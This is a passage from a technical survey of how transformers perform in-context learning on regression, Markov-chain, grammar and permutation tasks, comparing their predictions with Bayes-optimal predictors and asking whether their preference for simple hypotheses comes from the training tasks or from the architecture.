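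Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In the example with input $(1,1)$ and label 1, each step changes $w$ by $2\alpha(1-w_1-w_2)$ times $(1,1)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the weights start at zero and $\alpha=0.1$, they are $(0.2,0.2)$ after one step, $(0.32,0.32)$ after two and about $(0.44,0.44)$ after four. With more steps, they approach the minimum-norm solution, $(0.5,0.5)$. Stopping after four steps gives nearly the same answer as ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25.

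If each layer of a transformer can do only a limited part of this work, a shallow network will produce weights that are too short. That would explain the order in the table, though the experiment compared only predictions, not how the networks computed them. The noiseless training tasks call for no penalty, so the two- to four-layer models were more biased toward short weight vectors than those tasks justified. This excess bias disappeared in deeper models, so limited computation is a more likely cause than a general bias of transformers toward small weights.

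*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) mathematically analyses how training affects a single layer of simplified attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions. When the training prompts have finite length, the layer's error never reaches zero. But if the prompts are long enough in both training and testing, the layer can predict nearly as well as the best linear fit.

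There is now evidence against the idea that larger transformers run plain gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reads out a prediction after every layer of a trained model and finds that the predictions improve at a second-order rate, which is faster than gradient descent allows. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can carry out ridge regression to any desired precision, but not that training finds the weights to do so.

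Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, constructed a two-layer network that computes the least-squares line without iteration. The first layer subtracts the averages of the inputs and labels, and the second calculates the slope, using the network's normalisation step to divide. Hagiwara then found this solution in a small trained network. That network had only one input variable and a simplified form of attention, and it was trained to match the least-squares prediction itself, so the finding may not carry over to the models of 2022. The choice of procedure matters little for the question of simplicity, because all of these methods reach the same minimum-norm answer if they run to completion.

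### The prior behind the small norm

Among all the weight vectors that fit the examples, the large models consistently use the shortest. The Bayes-optimal predictor for these tasks does the same, because the Gaussian prior is centred at zero and treats all directions alike, so the posterior mean has no component that the examples don't support. These results therefore don't show that transformers have a bias of their own toward simple functions, since a predictor without one would show the same preference.

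Preferring the minimum-norm solution does not mean that the model predicts a simple true function. In Garg and colleagues' tasks, the squared length of a weight vector averages 20. After ten noiseless examples, the squared length of the minimum-norm solution averages only 10, so the weight vector of a typical training function is considerably longer than the one the model applies. The minimum-norm solution is shorter because it is the average of many longer vectors that fit the examples, and the components that the examples leave undetermined cancel in the average.

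Other priors lead to other answers. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the Bayes-optimal weights for a normal prior with any mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. In the notation used here, they are

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}(X^\top y+\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}\mu).$$

The estimate shrinks towards the prior's mean, and the prior's covariance determines how strongly it shrinks in each direction. Suppose the training weight vectors are centred on $(2,0)$, with variance 1 in each direction. Given the input $(1,1)$ with label 1 and almost no noise, the best weights are $(1.5,-0.5)$, the point on the line $w_1+w_2=1$ closest to $(2,0)$. Their squared norm is 2.5, five times that of the shortest fit. If the prior is instead centred on zero, with variance 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the best weights for the same example are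 $(0.8,0.2)$.

If the small-norm preference comes from the training tasks, changing those tasks should change the preference. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on sparse functions, with only three of the 20 weights nonzero. They compared it with Lasso, a version of least squares that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The figures for minimum-norm least squares follow from the formula $1-k/20$, which also holds for sparse functions when the inputs are random in this way.

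| Examples in the prompt | Transformer | Lasso | Minimum-norm least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The architecture was the same, but the model no longer favoured the shortest vector. Its slight lead over Lasso after five examples is consistent with Bayesian prediction, since Lasso only approximates the best answer for these tasks. Panwar and colleagues note that Lasso finds the single most probable vector under a related prior, while the posterior mean for sparse functions appears intractable to compute.

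Panwar and colleagues extended the test to several more priors. In one, every weight was either $+1$ or $-1$, so all weight vectors in training had the same length and none was sparse. With more than ten examples in 20 dimensions, the weights the transformer applied began to cluster around $+1$ and $-1$. In eight dimensions, they could approximate the posterior mean by random sampling, and the transformer's predictions were close to it.

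Another of their experiments mixed two groups of 10-dimensional functions. The first weight was $3$ in one group and $-3$ in the other, and the remaining weights were standard normal. With fewer than ten examples, minimum-norm least squares would shrink the first weight towards zero. The weights implied by the transformer's predictions matched the posterior mean for the mixture almost exactly at every prompt length.

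In each of these cases, the model favoured whatever structure its training tasks had. The transformer could still have a bias of its own, but ordinary linear regression cannot reveal it, because the prior and any such bias would favour the same vector. A better test would include both simple and complex functions in the training tasks, such as weight vectors that use either half or all of the dimensions.

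### Prompts outside the training range

If a transformer had learned least squares as a general method, it would work equally well on larger or smaller numbers. Garg and colleagues multiplied either the weight vector or all the inputs, including the query, by a constant and measured the error after 40 examples. Least squares has zero error in every case.

| Factor | Error with scaled weights | Error with scaled inputs |
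|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

They concluded that the model had learned linear regression "to some generality". Later studies are less favourable. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* derives similar behaviour for a single-layer model on shifted prompts, including a failure that Garg and colleagues had observed. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 examples and five unknowns. Multiplying the inputs by ten multiplied the mean squared error by $10^8$, although gradient descent works well under such a change. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) concludes from similar failures that its models did not use linear regression at all.

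Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) looked for the cause in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. They trained transformers on noiseless polynomials of a single variable, with coefficients drawn uniformly from $-1$ to $1$, and tested them with coefficients from wider ranges. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 on the training range, 0.04 on a range twice as wide, 0.62 at three times the width and 27 at ten times. Larger coefficients produce larger labels, but that explains only part of the increase, since the error at ten times the width is about 60% of the average squared label. Least squares was exact on every range.

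One cause is the normalisation step just before the output, which rescales the network's internal numbers to a standard size. Naim and colleagues prove that this step caps the size of any prediction. Retraining without it removed the cap, but the error still grew sharply with larger coefficients. The second cause they identify is attention, which can concentrate on only a few of the examples in an unfamiliar prompt. Longer training, a wider training range and rescaling each prompt by the size of its labels did not remove the problem.

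Because of these failures, the claim that transformers match least squares applies only to prompts like those used in training. The failures are weak evidence for a simplicity preference, even though a limit on the output makes large functions look smaller than they are. A simplicity preference is a preference among functions that fit the examples, and these models stop fitting them.

### Do matching predictions identify the prior?

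So far the argument runs from predictions back to priors: the transformer predicts what a Gaussian prior implies, so it has learned a Gaussian prior. To make the comparison more direct, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* introduced a way to recover the weights that a model applies to a prompt. The experimenter keeps the examples fixed and asks for predictions on many new inputs $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$. Least squares then finds the weights that best reproduce the answers $\hat y_i$:

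$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\sum_{i=1}^m(\hat y_i-w^\top x'_i)^2 .$$

Panwar and colleagues obtained the weights the same way, using twice as many new inputs as dimensions. This gives one weight vector per prompt, which can be compared with the minimum-norm solution, the ridge solution or the true weights. If the model's predictions are not linear in the query, the vector gives only the closest linear function to them.

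Recovered weights still don't show how uncertain the model is. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) illustrates this with the input $(1,1)$ and label 1. It compares the Gaussian prior with a spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight is either close to zero (the spike) or drawn from a wide distribution (the slab). Both priors give the same posterior mean, $(0.5,0.5)$.

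A simplified version, without noise, shows why. Suppose exactly one of the two weights is nonzero, each with equal probability, and its value is standard normal. Only $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ then fit the example, and they are equally probable, so their average is $(0.5,0.5)$. For the query $(1,-1)$, the first vector gives $1$ and the second gives $-1$, so the mean prediction is 0. Under the Gaussian prior the mean prediction is also 0, but the possible answers form a single bell curve around it. A model trained with squared error outputs only the mean, so it would answer 0 under either prior, and this prompt could not show which prior it had learned.

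Any prior that treats the two weights alike gives the same result on this prompt, because the two mean weights must be equal and add up to 1. A less symmetrical prompt can distinguish the priors. With the input $(2,1)$ and label 2, the Gaussian prior gives mean weights of $(0.8,0.4)$. Under the simplified sparse prior, the candidates are $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, with probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31, and the mean is about $(0.69,0.62)$. Agreement over many varied prompts is therefore much better evidence about the prior than agreement on one. The 2022 experiments did average over many random prompts, but they compared the transformers with a short list of known methods, and a close match to one of them does not rule out every other prior.

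### Sampling the learned prior

Aswadi and colleagues recover the whole distribution over tasks with a method called predictive Monte Carlo. They have the model continue a prompt with data it generates, then measure which task those data would have come from.

For example, suppose we use the learning rule from the previous section to generate coin flips. The rule predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, and we sample each flip from its prediction given the earlier ones. The first flip is heads with probability 1/2. If it lands heads, the probability of heads on the second rises to 2/3, and later flips keep shifting the prediction until the proportion of heads settles down. Different runs settle at different proportions, and over many runs these proportions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is the prior from which the rule was derived. A rule that always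 predicted 1/2 would start with the same prediction, but all its runs would settle near 1/2.

For linear regression, the procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a prompt, which may be empty, and draw a new input from the training distribution.
2. Draw a label at random from the model's predicted distribution, and add the input and label to the prompt.
3. Repeat this many times, then fit a weight vector to the whole sequence by least squares.
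4. Start again from the original prompt to obtain another vector, and continue until there are enough to show their distribution.

The vectors are samples from the learned prior if the prompt is empty, and from the model's posterior if it contains examples. In the simplified sparse case, a run that drew the label $1$ for the query $(1,-1)$ would produce $(1,0)$, and one that drew $-1$ would produce $(0,1)$. Under the Gaussian prior, the vectors would spread along the line $w_1+w_2=1$.

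The method requires a model that outputs a distribution over labels, so Aswadi and colleagues divided the label range into 256 intervals and trained two-layer transformers to predict a probability for each. The functions had eight dimensions and the noise variance was 0.25. Each model trained on a fixed list of between one and 65,536 weight vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution. To recover a prior, the researchers generated 3,000 sequences of 56 steps. At that length, label noise adds an error of about 0.07 to each recovered weight, which is small compared with the prior's standard deviation of 1.

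With eight vectors in the list, the recovered prior matched those eight and not the normal distribution they came from. After a prompt of eight examples generated from one of these vectors, the recovered posterior also closely matched the exact posterior. This confirms for the full distribution, not only its mean, that a transformer can learn its prior from its training tasks.

With longer lists, the recovered posterior moved away from the Bayes-optimal answer for the list and towards the one for the normal distribution. The recovered prior is less informative in these cases, because a list of many thousands of vectors resembles the distribution it was drawn from.

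When the model trained on eight vectors received a prompt generated from a new vector, the recovered posterior matched neither the exact posterior for the list nor the one for the normal distribution. The model may really have a different posterior on such prompts, or the method may fail there. The method assumes that the model's probabilities for a sequence of examples do not depend on their order, at least in the long run, and a trained transformer may violate this assumption. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct, and no computationally feasible test of the assumption yet exists for trained transformers.

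## Which hypothesis wins when a simple and a complex one both fit?

Ordinary linear regression cannot separate a transformer's own preference from that of its training tasks, because all the training functions come from one class. Deora and colleagues trained transformers on two classes at once, a simple one and a complex one that contains it. They did this with Markov chains, linear regression and small grammars. (Panwar and colleagues had earlier mixed Fourier series of different complexity.)

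When the simple class is nested inside the complex one, no number of examples can rule out the complex class, so a transformer could always use it. This would reduce accuracy mainly in short prompts, where there are few examples from which to estimate the complex class's additional unknowns.

### Three pairs of nested classes

The Markov chains had three symbols. Each 300-symbol training sequence came from a new random transition table, which was equally likely to be of order 1 or order 3. Each row of the table was drawn uniformly from all possible sets of next-symbol probabilities. A six-layer transformer learned to predict each symbol from the ones before it.

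Deora and colleagues tested the model on sequences generated from new tables. They used KL divergence to compare its final prediction with four reference predictors: a uniform guess and the estimates from bigram, trigram and tetragram counts. The trained model was closest to the bigram estimates on order-1 sequences and to the tetragram estimates on order-3 sequences. A two-layer transformer trained on orders 1 and 2 likewise matched the bigram estimates on order-1 sequences and the trigram estimates on order-2 sequences. Earlier work had already found bigram counting in transformers, but those models were trained only on order-1 chains, so it didn't test selection between orders.

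Short prompts best distinguish the simple hypothesis from the complex one. On order-1 prompts, the predictions of a model trained on sequences of 400 symbols were close to the bigram estimates at every prompt length. Their distance from the tetragram estimates was large for short prompts and shrank as the two sets of estimates converged.

In the regression experiments, half of the training functions were complex, using all $d$ dimensions, and half were simple, using only the first $d/2$, with $d$ equal to 10 or 20. The two reference predictors were minimum-norm least squares in all $d$ dimensions and least squares in the first $d/2$. Both predictors exactly fit prompts with at least $d/2$ but fewer than $d$ examples of a simple function. On these prompts, the transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the half-dimensional predictor, averaged over 2,000 prompts. When the examples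 came from a complex function, the transformer followed the full-dimensional predictor.

The third pair consists of probabilistic grammars, which generate strings by applying rewriting rules, called productions, at random. A complex grammar builds strings from two-letter blocks, using four productions for the blocks ab, ba, aa and bb. A simple grammar has only the productions for ab and ba. Each training sequence consists of strings from a single grammar with newly drawn production probabilities, joined until they total 50 symbols.

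The test prompts contained only one-block strings and stopped after the first letter of a block. If that letter is a, only b can follow it in a simple grammar, but a complex grammar also allows a second a. On prompts from a simple grammar, the model's output closely matched that grammar's probabilities, so it assigned almost no probability to a repeated letter. On prompts from a complex grammar, its output was closer to the complex grammar's probabilities. The model did worse on very short prompts of either kind.

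### Why the larger class loses

Deora and colleagues explain these results by the weights a Bayes-optimal predictor gives each class. If both classes are equally common in training, their prior probabilities cancel, and the weights after a prompt $X$ depend only on the marginal likelihood $p(X\mid s)$ of each class $s$. The marginal likelihood is an average over all the functions in a class, so it falls when most of them fit the prompt badly, even if one fits perfectly.

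The effect is easiest to see when one can count the functions. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) uses two classes of functions on the numbers 0 to 15. The complex class contains all of the roughly 21 trillion bijections, or one-to-one matchings of the 16 inputs with the 16 outputs. The simple class contains only the 16 rotations, which add a constant and start again at 0 after 15. A coin flip picks the class, and every function in that class is equally likely.

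Suppose the first example maps 3 to 5. One sixteenth of the rotations do this, and so do one sixteenth of the bijections, so the example favors neither class. The only rotation left is adding 2, which maps 7 to 9. One fifteenth of the remaining bijections also map 7 to 9, since 15 outputs are unused. If the second example maps 7 to 9, it is therefore 15 times as probable under the rotations as under the bijections. A third example that fits adding 2 is 14 times as probable, and so on.

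| Examples that fit a rotation | Marginal likelihood of rotations relative to bijections | Posterior probability of the rotation class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 210 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 2,730 | 0.9996 |

Both classes fit all of these examples and are equally common in training. The rotations win because there are far fewer of them, so each one gets a larger share of its class's probability. Each rotation has a prior probability of about 1 in 32, compared with about 1 in 42 trillion for any other bijection. If the computer drew all its functions from the full set of bijections, a rotation would be no more probable than any other function. Examples that fit a rotation would then narrow the next output only to the unused numbers.

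### The price of a parameter

Transition probabilities and regression weights are continuous, so one measures how much of the class fits the data instead of counting the functions that fit. After $T$ observations, the values of a parameter that fit nearly as well as the best one lie in a range whose width is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. The average likelihood over all values is therefore roughly the best likelihood multiplied by $1/\sqrt T$. For eight heads in ten coin flips, averaging the likelihood over all possible biases gives 0.30 times the likelihood of the best bias, 0.8, which is close to the estimate of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$.

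On a logarithmic scale, each parameter subtracts about half of $\log T$. For the $V^s(V-1)$ free probabilities of an order-$s$ chain, this gives the approximation that Deora and colleagues use:

$$\log p(X\mid s)\approx \log p(X\mid \hat P_s)-\frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T .$$

Here $\hat P_s$ is the transition table of order $s$ that best fits the prompt. Statisticians call this approximation the Bayesian information criterion, and it contains no prior preference for low orders.

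With three symbols and $T=300$, the natural logarithm of $T$ is 5.7. The penalty is 17 nats (units of natural logarithm) for the 6 free probabilities of an order-1 chain and 154 nats for the 54 of an order-3 chain, a difference of 137 nats. If the source has order 1, the 48 extra probabilities capture no real structure, but they still improve the fit by chance, by about half a nat each or 24 nats in all. Order 1 is therefore ahead by 113 nats, or odds of about $10^{49}$ to 1.

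Those odds are far too high, because the approximation penalizes each parameter as if all 300 symbols helped to estimate it, but each run of three symbols occurs only about 11 times in such a prompt. One can instead calculate the average marginal likelihoods exactly for random transition tables. If all runs occur equally often, order 1 is favored by about 30 nats, which still corresponds to odds of more than a trillion to one.

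For prompts from an order-3 chain, the approximation picks the wrong class. Knowing three previous symbols instead of one improves the prediction by about 0.24 nats per symbol on average, or about 70 nats over 300 symbols. Even with 24 more from chance, that is less than the penalty of 137, and the approximation would not favour order 3 until the prompt had more than about 500 symbols. In the exact calculation, order 3 already leads by about 40 nats at 300 symbols. The trained model follows tetragram counts at that length, as the exact calculation predicts. (Deora and colleagues present their formula as an approximation for long prompts.)

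The grammars also allow an exact comparison. After $N$ blocks without a repeated letter, the marginal likelihood of the simple class is $(N+2)(N+3)/6$ times that of the complex class. A 50-symbol test prompt holds about 16 complete blocks, for which the ratio is 57. After two blocks the ratio is only 3.3, so even the best possible predictor would be unsure of the class.

### Regression with an exact fit

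In regression without noise, the evidence for the simple class can become conclusive while both solutions still fit. With $d=20$, ten examples of a simple function determine its ten weights, which then predict the eleventh label. A function from the simple class always matches this prediction, while a function that uses all 20 dimensions matches it with probability zero, even though some 20-dimensional weight vector still fits all eleven examples.

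From eleven examples on, the Bayes-optimal predictor therefore uses only the half-dimensional solution. Deora and colleagues derive a large but finite advantage for the simple class over this whole range, which understates the advantage. Because the Bayes-optimal predictor gives the complex class no weight, any remaining distance between the transformer and the half-dimensional solution is an error and can't be justified as hedging between the two classes.

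With exactly $d/2$ examples, the first half of the dimensions is enough to fit any labels, so a perfect fit does not test the simple class. The marginal likelihood of each class then depends on how typical the labels are of that class. For $d=20$ and ten examples of a simple function, the log marginal likelihood is about 5 nats higher for the simple class on average, which corresponds to odds of more than 100 to 1.

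In very small problems, the complex class can be more probable. The earlier prompt has input $(1,1)$ and label 2. If training mixes vectors of the form $(w_1,0)$ with vectors that use both dimensions, the label has variance 1 under the simple class and 2 under the complex class. A label as large as 2 is therefore more typical of the complex class, and the simple class has a posterior probability of only 0.34. For the query $(1,0)$, the Bayes-optimal answer is then 1.34, which lies between the sparse vector's prediction of 2 and the shorter vector's prediction of 1. If the label were 0.5 instead of 2, the simple class would have a probability of 0.57.

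### Training on the complex class alone

Transformers do not seem to have a strong built-in preference for low-order chains, since models trained only on high-order chains do not show one. Deora and colleagues trained one transformer only on order-3 chains and another only on order-2 chains, then gave both order-1 sequences. The order-3 model stayed closest to tetragram estimates and the order-2 model to trigram estimates, although bigram estimates would have been more accurate.

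The regression control gave the same result. A transformer trained only on functions of all $d$ dimensions followed the full-dimensional least-squares solution, even when the examples came from a function of $d/2$ dimensions. This model still used the shortest vector that fit the examples, but its Gaussian training tasks explain that preference too.

These controls are the paper's strongest evidence about where the preference comes from. Removing the simple class from the training tasks removed the preference for it, although the architecture and training algorithm stayed the same. The Bayes-optimal predictor changes in the same way. As with rotations, order-1 tables occupy no measurable share of the space of order-3 tables, so training on random order-3 tables gives no basis for expecting one. The controls don't rule out a smaller bias that appears only when both classes are present. Detecting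 one would require varying the training and comparing the results with the Bayes-optimal predictor's.

### Mixtures, model size and other networks

Deora and colleagues varied the share of order-1 sequences in training from 0.1 to 0.9. Even at the lowest shares, the model learned to use bigrams on order-1 prompts. As the share rose, the model took longer to learn to use tetragrams on order-3 prompts. When order-1 sequences made up a large majority of the training data, it tended to predict from bigrams on both order-1 and order-3 prompts.

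Such a change would barely affect the Bayes-optimal predictor. If order-1 chains are nine times as common as order-3 chains, the prior odds favor them by 2.2 nats, but a typical order-3 prompt of 300 symbols provides about 40 nats of evidence for order 3. The failure on order-3 prompts is therefore a departure from Bayes-optimal prediction towards the simpler class. The likely cause is slow learning, since rare sequences contribute little to the loss. Doubling the batch from 32 to 64 sequences, which does not change the Bayes-optimal predictor, let the model learn tetragrams at shares where it had failed before.

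Small networks showed a similar asymmetry. A six-layer transformer with an embedding dimension of 30 (the number of values the network stores for each position) learned bigrams for order-1 prompts but not tetragrams for order-3 prompts. All the wider networks learned both, and the widest learned fastest. Two-layer transformers with a single attention head in the second layer also matched tetragrams less closely than deeper models did. Limited capacity or training can thus make a transformer favour bigrams too much, but the effect shrinks as either increases.

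In the regression experiments, training started with vectors of $d/4$ dimensions, and the number of dimensions rose every 2,000 steps. Starting with fewer dimensions might itself favour simple functions, so Deora and colleagues repeated the training with equal shares of both classes from the beginning. On prompts of 15 examples with $d=20$, the model still ended at the half-dimensional solution but took much longer to reach it.

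LSTMs also learned to tell the two orders apart, but only at much larger sizes than the transformers needed. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. A preference that appears in two such different architectures is more likely to come from the tasks they share, though this computation is evidently easier for transformers.

### Orders missing from the training tasks

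Deora and colleagues tested a model trained on sources of orders 1 and 3 on sequences from order-2 and order-4 sources, which did not exactly match either training class. On order-4 sequences, the model's output was closest to tetragram estimates, which use the previous three symbols, the highest order in its training data. It did not extend its counting to contexts of four symbols.

On order-2 sequences, the model's predictions were closer to the trigram and tetragram references than to the bigram reference, but neither of those two was clearly the closest. At 300 symbols, the relative gap between the closest and second-closest reference was only 0.11, compared with 1.62 on order-1 sequences and 1.07 on order-3 sequences. This small gap could arise even if the model had not partially discovered order 2. When the source has order 2, trigram and tetragram counts estimate the same probabilities,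 but tetragram counts are noisier. The Bayes-optimal predictor for orders 1 and 3 would use tetragram counts and pull them towards a uniform guess, because each run of three symbols is rare. Its predictions could then be about equally far from the trigram and tetragram references.

### Tests against exact class probabilities

Deora and colleagues compared their models with the estimates that each class would give, and not with the Bayes-optimal mixture of the two. Their results establish which class dominates, but they cannot detect a model that favours the simple class a little too strongly. Dalal and colleagues designed their tasks to measure this. In the rotation task, for example, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives the output that fits the rotation a probability of

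$$p(\mathcal R\mid D_k)+\frac{1-p(\mathcal R\mid D_k)}{16-k}$$

after $k$ examples, where $p(\mathcal R\mid D_k)$ is the posterior probability of the rotation class. After two examples this is 0.942. One can put the transformer's own probability for that output into the formula and solve for the class probability that its prediction implies.

A transformer with 2.8 million weights, trained on equal shares of rotations and bijections, came close to the exact values. Its implied class probability was off by 0.04 on average. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, was off by 0.12 bits, compared with 0.005 bits for a model with 152 million weights. When an example contradicted the rotation, the smaller model correctly dropped the rotation class in a single step.

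The match was even closer for involutions, which are functions that swap symbols in pairs, so if 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3. There are about two million of them on 16 symbols, still a tiny fraction of all bijections. The model's implied class probability was off by only 0.004, so any extra preference for the simple class must be very small.

The same work also identifies conditions where the preference never develops. The table gives the average entropy error, in bits, for each simple class when the alternative was the full set of bijections. In one version, every symbol kept its meaning across prompts. In the other, the symbols got new labels for each prompt, and rotations also came with a key to those labels.

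| Simple class | Fixed symbols | Relabelled symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Involutions | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Affine maps, $x\mapsto ax+b$ modulo 17 | 1.11 | also failed (no figure) |

The models in the failed cases learned that an output cannot occur twice, which is the correct rule for a random bijection. But they did not learn to recognise the simple class, so they treated its functions as arbitrary members of the larger class. To recognise an involution, a network only has to find an earlier output that equals the current input and look up the input that produced it. Rotations require modular addition, and affine maps also require modular division. A model with 25 million weights did no better on affine maps than the small one, and a model with 316 million did barely better on relabelled rotations. Dalal and colleagues did not try a gradual training schedule or longer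 training on the affine maps, so another training method might succeed.

Even on rotations with fixed symbols, the model took about 80,000 training steps to start favouring rotations, the simple class. Until then it only ruled out outputs that had already been used, and the shift was quite sudden. Starting training with 95% rotations and gradually reducing the share to half made the shift happen about five times sooner.

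Incomplete learning made the small Markov models rely too much on the simpler class, but here it led to too much reliance on the more complex one. Both results make sense if a network first learns whatever is easiest for it to compute. Bigram counts are easier to compute than tetragram counts, and excluding used outputs is easier than the modular arithmetic needed for rotations, even though rotations form the much smaller class.

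Dalal and colleagues included two non-nested classes, involutions and functions that move symbols in cycles of three. On 12 symbols, there are 10,395 involutions and 246,400 functions of the other class. The model's implied class probabilities were off by about 0.001. So the transformers could weigh classes in general and did not depend on a rule such as "use the smaller class until something contradicts it".

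Other mixtures give similar results. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on three families of 64-symbol Markov chains in equal shares, without revealing which family each chain came from. In two runs, four-layer models had expected losses only 0.005 and 0.003 bits above that of the exact Bayesian predictor after four symbols, when the family was still hard to identify. Wakayama and Suzuki report that a transformer trained on a mixture of regression families closely followed the Bayes-optimal predictor for that mixture. With more examples, it approached a predictor given the correct family in advance.

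### How a network might make the choice

A network that weighs two orders against each other needs both sets of counts and a record of how well each order has fit the prompt so far. Deora and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer made only of attention layers can compute every bigram probability in a prompt. Their extension to order 3 would need 27 attention heads (units that look up information in parallel) in one layer. The six-layer model in their main experiment had six heads per layer, so it probably uses some other method. Their proof covers only the counts, and they leave open how a trained model uses these to choose between orders.

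D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, found a circuit that does choose. In their tasks each symbol depends on a single earlier one, which might be one, two or three steps back, and the model has to infer the distance from the prompt. Three attention layers are enough:

1. The first layer scores how well each distance explains each symbol.
2. The second layer collects the scores from the whole prompt.
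3. The third layer copies the symbol at the distance with the highest total, from which the network predicts the next one.

Trained models showed the same attention patterns as this hand-built version, and two-layer attention-only models could not do the task. The trained models put nearly all their attention on the best-scoring distance, concentrating on it more than the Bayes-optimal predictor would. However, the transition table was the same in every sequence, so the network could store it in its weights. None of the hypotheses had free probabilities to estimate from the prompt, so the circuit needed no complexity penalty.

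Another circuit blends predictions from models of different orders instead of choosing one. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attention head can compare the latest symbols with those at every earlier position and give more weight to better matches. Suppose each matching symbol multiplies the weight by ten. In an order-2 task, a position then counts 100 if both symbols match, 10 if one does and 1 if neither does. When full matches are rare, partial ones make up most of the total, and the prediction moves towards that of a simpler model. A marker at the start of the sequence also lets the circuit add a constant to every count, which pulls estimates based on few observations towards a uniform guess.

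This blending could account for some caution in short prompts, but it cannot by itself explain the results of Deora and colleagues, because the multipliers are fixed once training ends. On long prompts, a head always follows tetragrams if its multipliers are large for all three previous symbols, and bigrams if only the multiplier for the latest symbol is large. A network that switches between the two on prompts of the same length must also compute something about which order fits.

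Context-tree weighting, a data-compression algorithm, is an exact method for a related problem: predicting variable-order Markov chains, in which the number of relevant symbols varies from context to context. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024) use it as the Bayes-optimal reference in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains*. They found that single-layer transformers fail on these chains. A workshop version of the work, *Transformers Learn to Compress Variable-Order Markov Chains In-Context* (2024), constructs a transformer with $D+2$ layers that closely imitates the algorithm for orders up to $D$. As with the other constructions, this does not show that training finds suitable weights.

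Reading the class probabilities out of a trained network would give more direct evidence. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) comes close to this for a finite list of tasks by comparing coefficients extracted from the network's hidden states with the exact posterior. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) still describes the mechanism for choosing between n-gram rules as an open question.

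## Does the preference come from the training tasks?

A transformer that Deora and colleagues trained only on complex tasks did not prefer simple ones. Two years earlier, Panwar and colleagues had trained transformers on Fourier series and varied how often each frequency appeared in the training functions. They obtained one model with no frequency preference, one that preferred low frequencies and one that preferred high frequencies. They concluded that transformers "do not add any extra inductive bias of their own".

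### Functions built from ten frequencies

In the first experiment, every training function was the sum of a constant, ten cosines and ten sines, with frequencies 1 to 10 on the interval from −5 to 5. All 21 coefficients came from a standard normal distribution, so no frequency was more common or typically stronger than another.

The experimenters measure which frequencies are present in the trained model's predictions by keeping the examples in the prompt fixed and asking for predictions at many other inputs. A discrete Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves, gives the coefficients $a_n$ and $b_n$ of the predicted function. The sum $a_n^2+b_n^2$ measures the strength of frequency $n$.

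In one test, the examples came from functions whose highest frequency was 4. After two examples, the predictions contained all ten frequencies at similar strength. After 21 examples, one for each coefficient, the frequencies above 4 had almost vanished. Least squares on the 21 waves, which is Bayes-optimal here, gave the same pattern.

A prompt with a single example shows why this predictor has no frequency preference. Suppose the label at input $x_1$ is 1. The coefficients with the smallest sum of squares that fit this example give every frequency the same amplitude, $\sqrt{a_n^2+b_n^2}=1/11$. Together the waves form a narrow spike at $x_1$. This function is the simplest fit as measured by norm, but it uses the highest available frequency, so it is complex by that measure.

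Training began with only functions of frequency 1 and added another frequency every 2,000 steps. This early exposure to low frequencies evidently left no lasting preference for them.

### A mixture that favours low frequencies

Panwar and colleagues trained a second model on ten function classes in equal shares. Functions in class $M$ contain the frequencies from 1 to $M$, so frequency $n$ occurs in $11-n$ of the classes, from all ten for frequency 1 down to one for frequency 10. On short prompts, this model clearly preferred low frequencies. With enough examples, it recovered the frequencies of the true function.

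The size of the effect is easy to calculate for one example with label 1. Assume that the coefficients in each class are scaled so that labels have variance 1. The label is then equally probable under all ten classes, and each keeps its weight of 1/10. Class $M$ on its own would give each of its frequencies an amplitude of $1/(M+1)$, so the Bayes-optimal mixture gives frequency $n$ an amplitude of

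$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{M=n}^{10}\frac{1}{M+1}.$$

| Frequency | Classes that contain it | Amplitude after training on one class | Amplitude after training on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.009 |

After a single example, the optimal predictor for the mixture already makes frequency 1 about 22 times as strong as frequency 10. (Panwar and colleagues also rescaled the classes, but with different constants, so these figures illustrate the effect and are not their measurements.)

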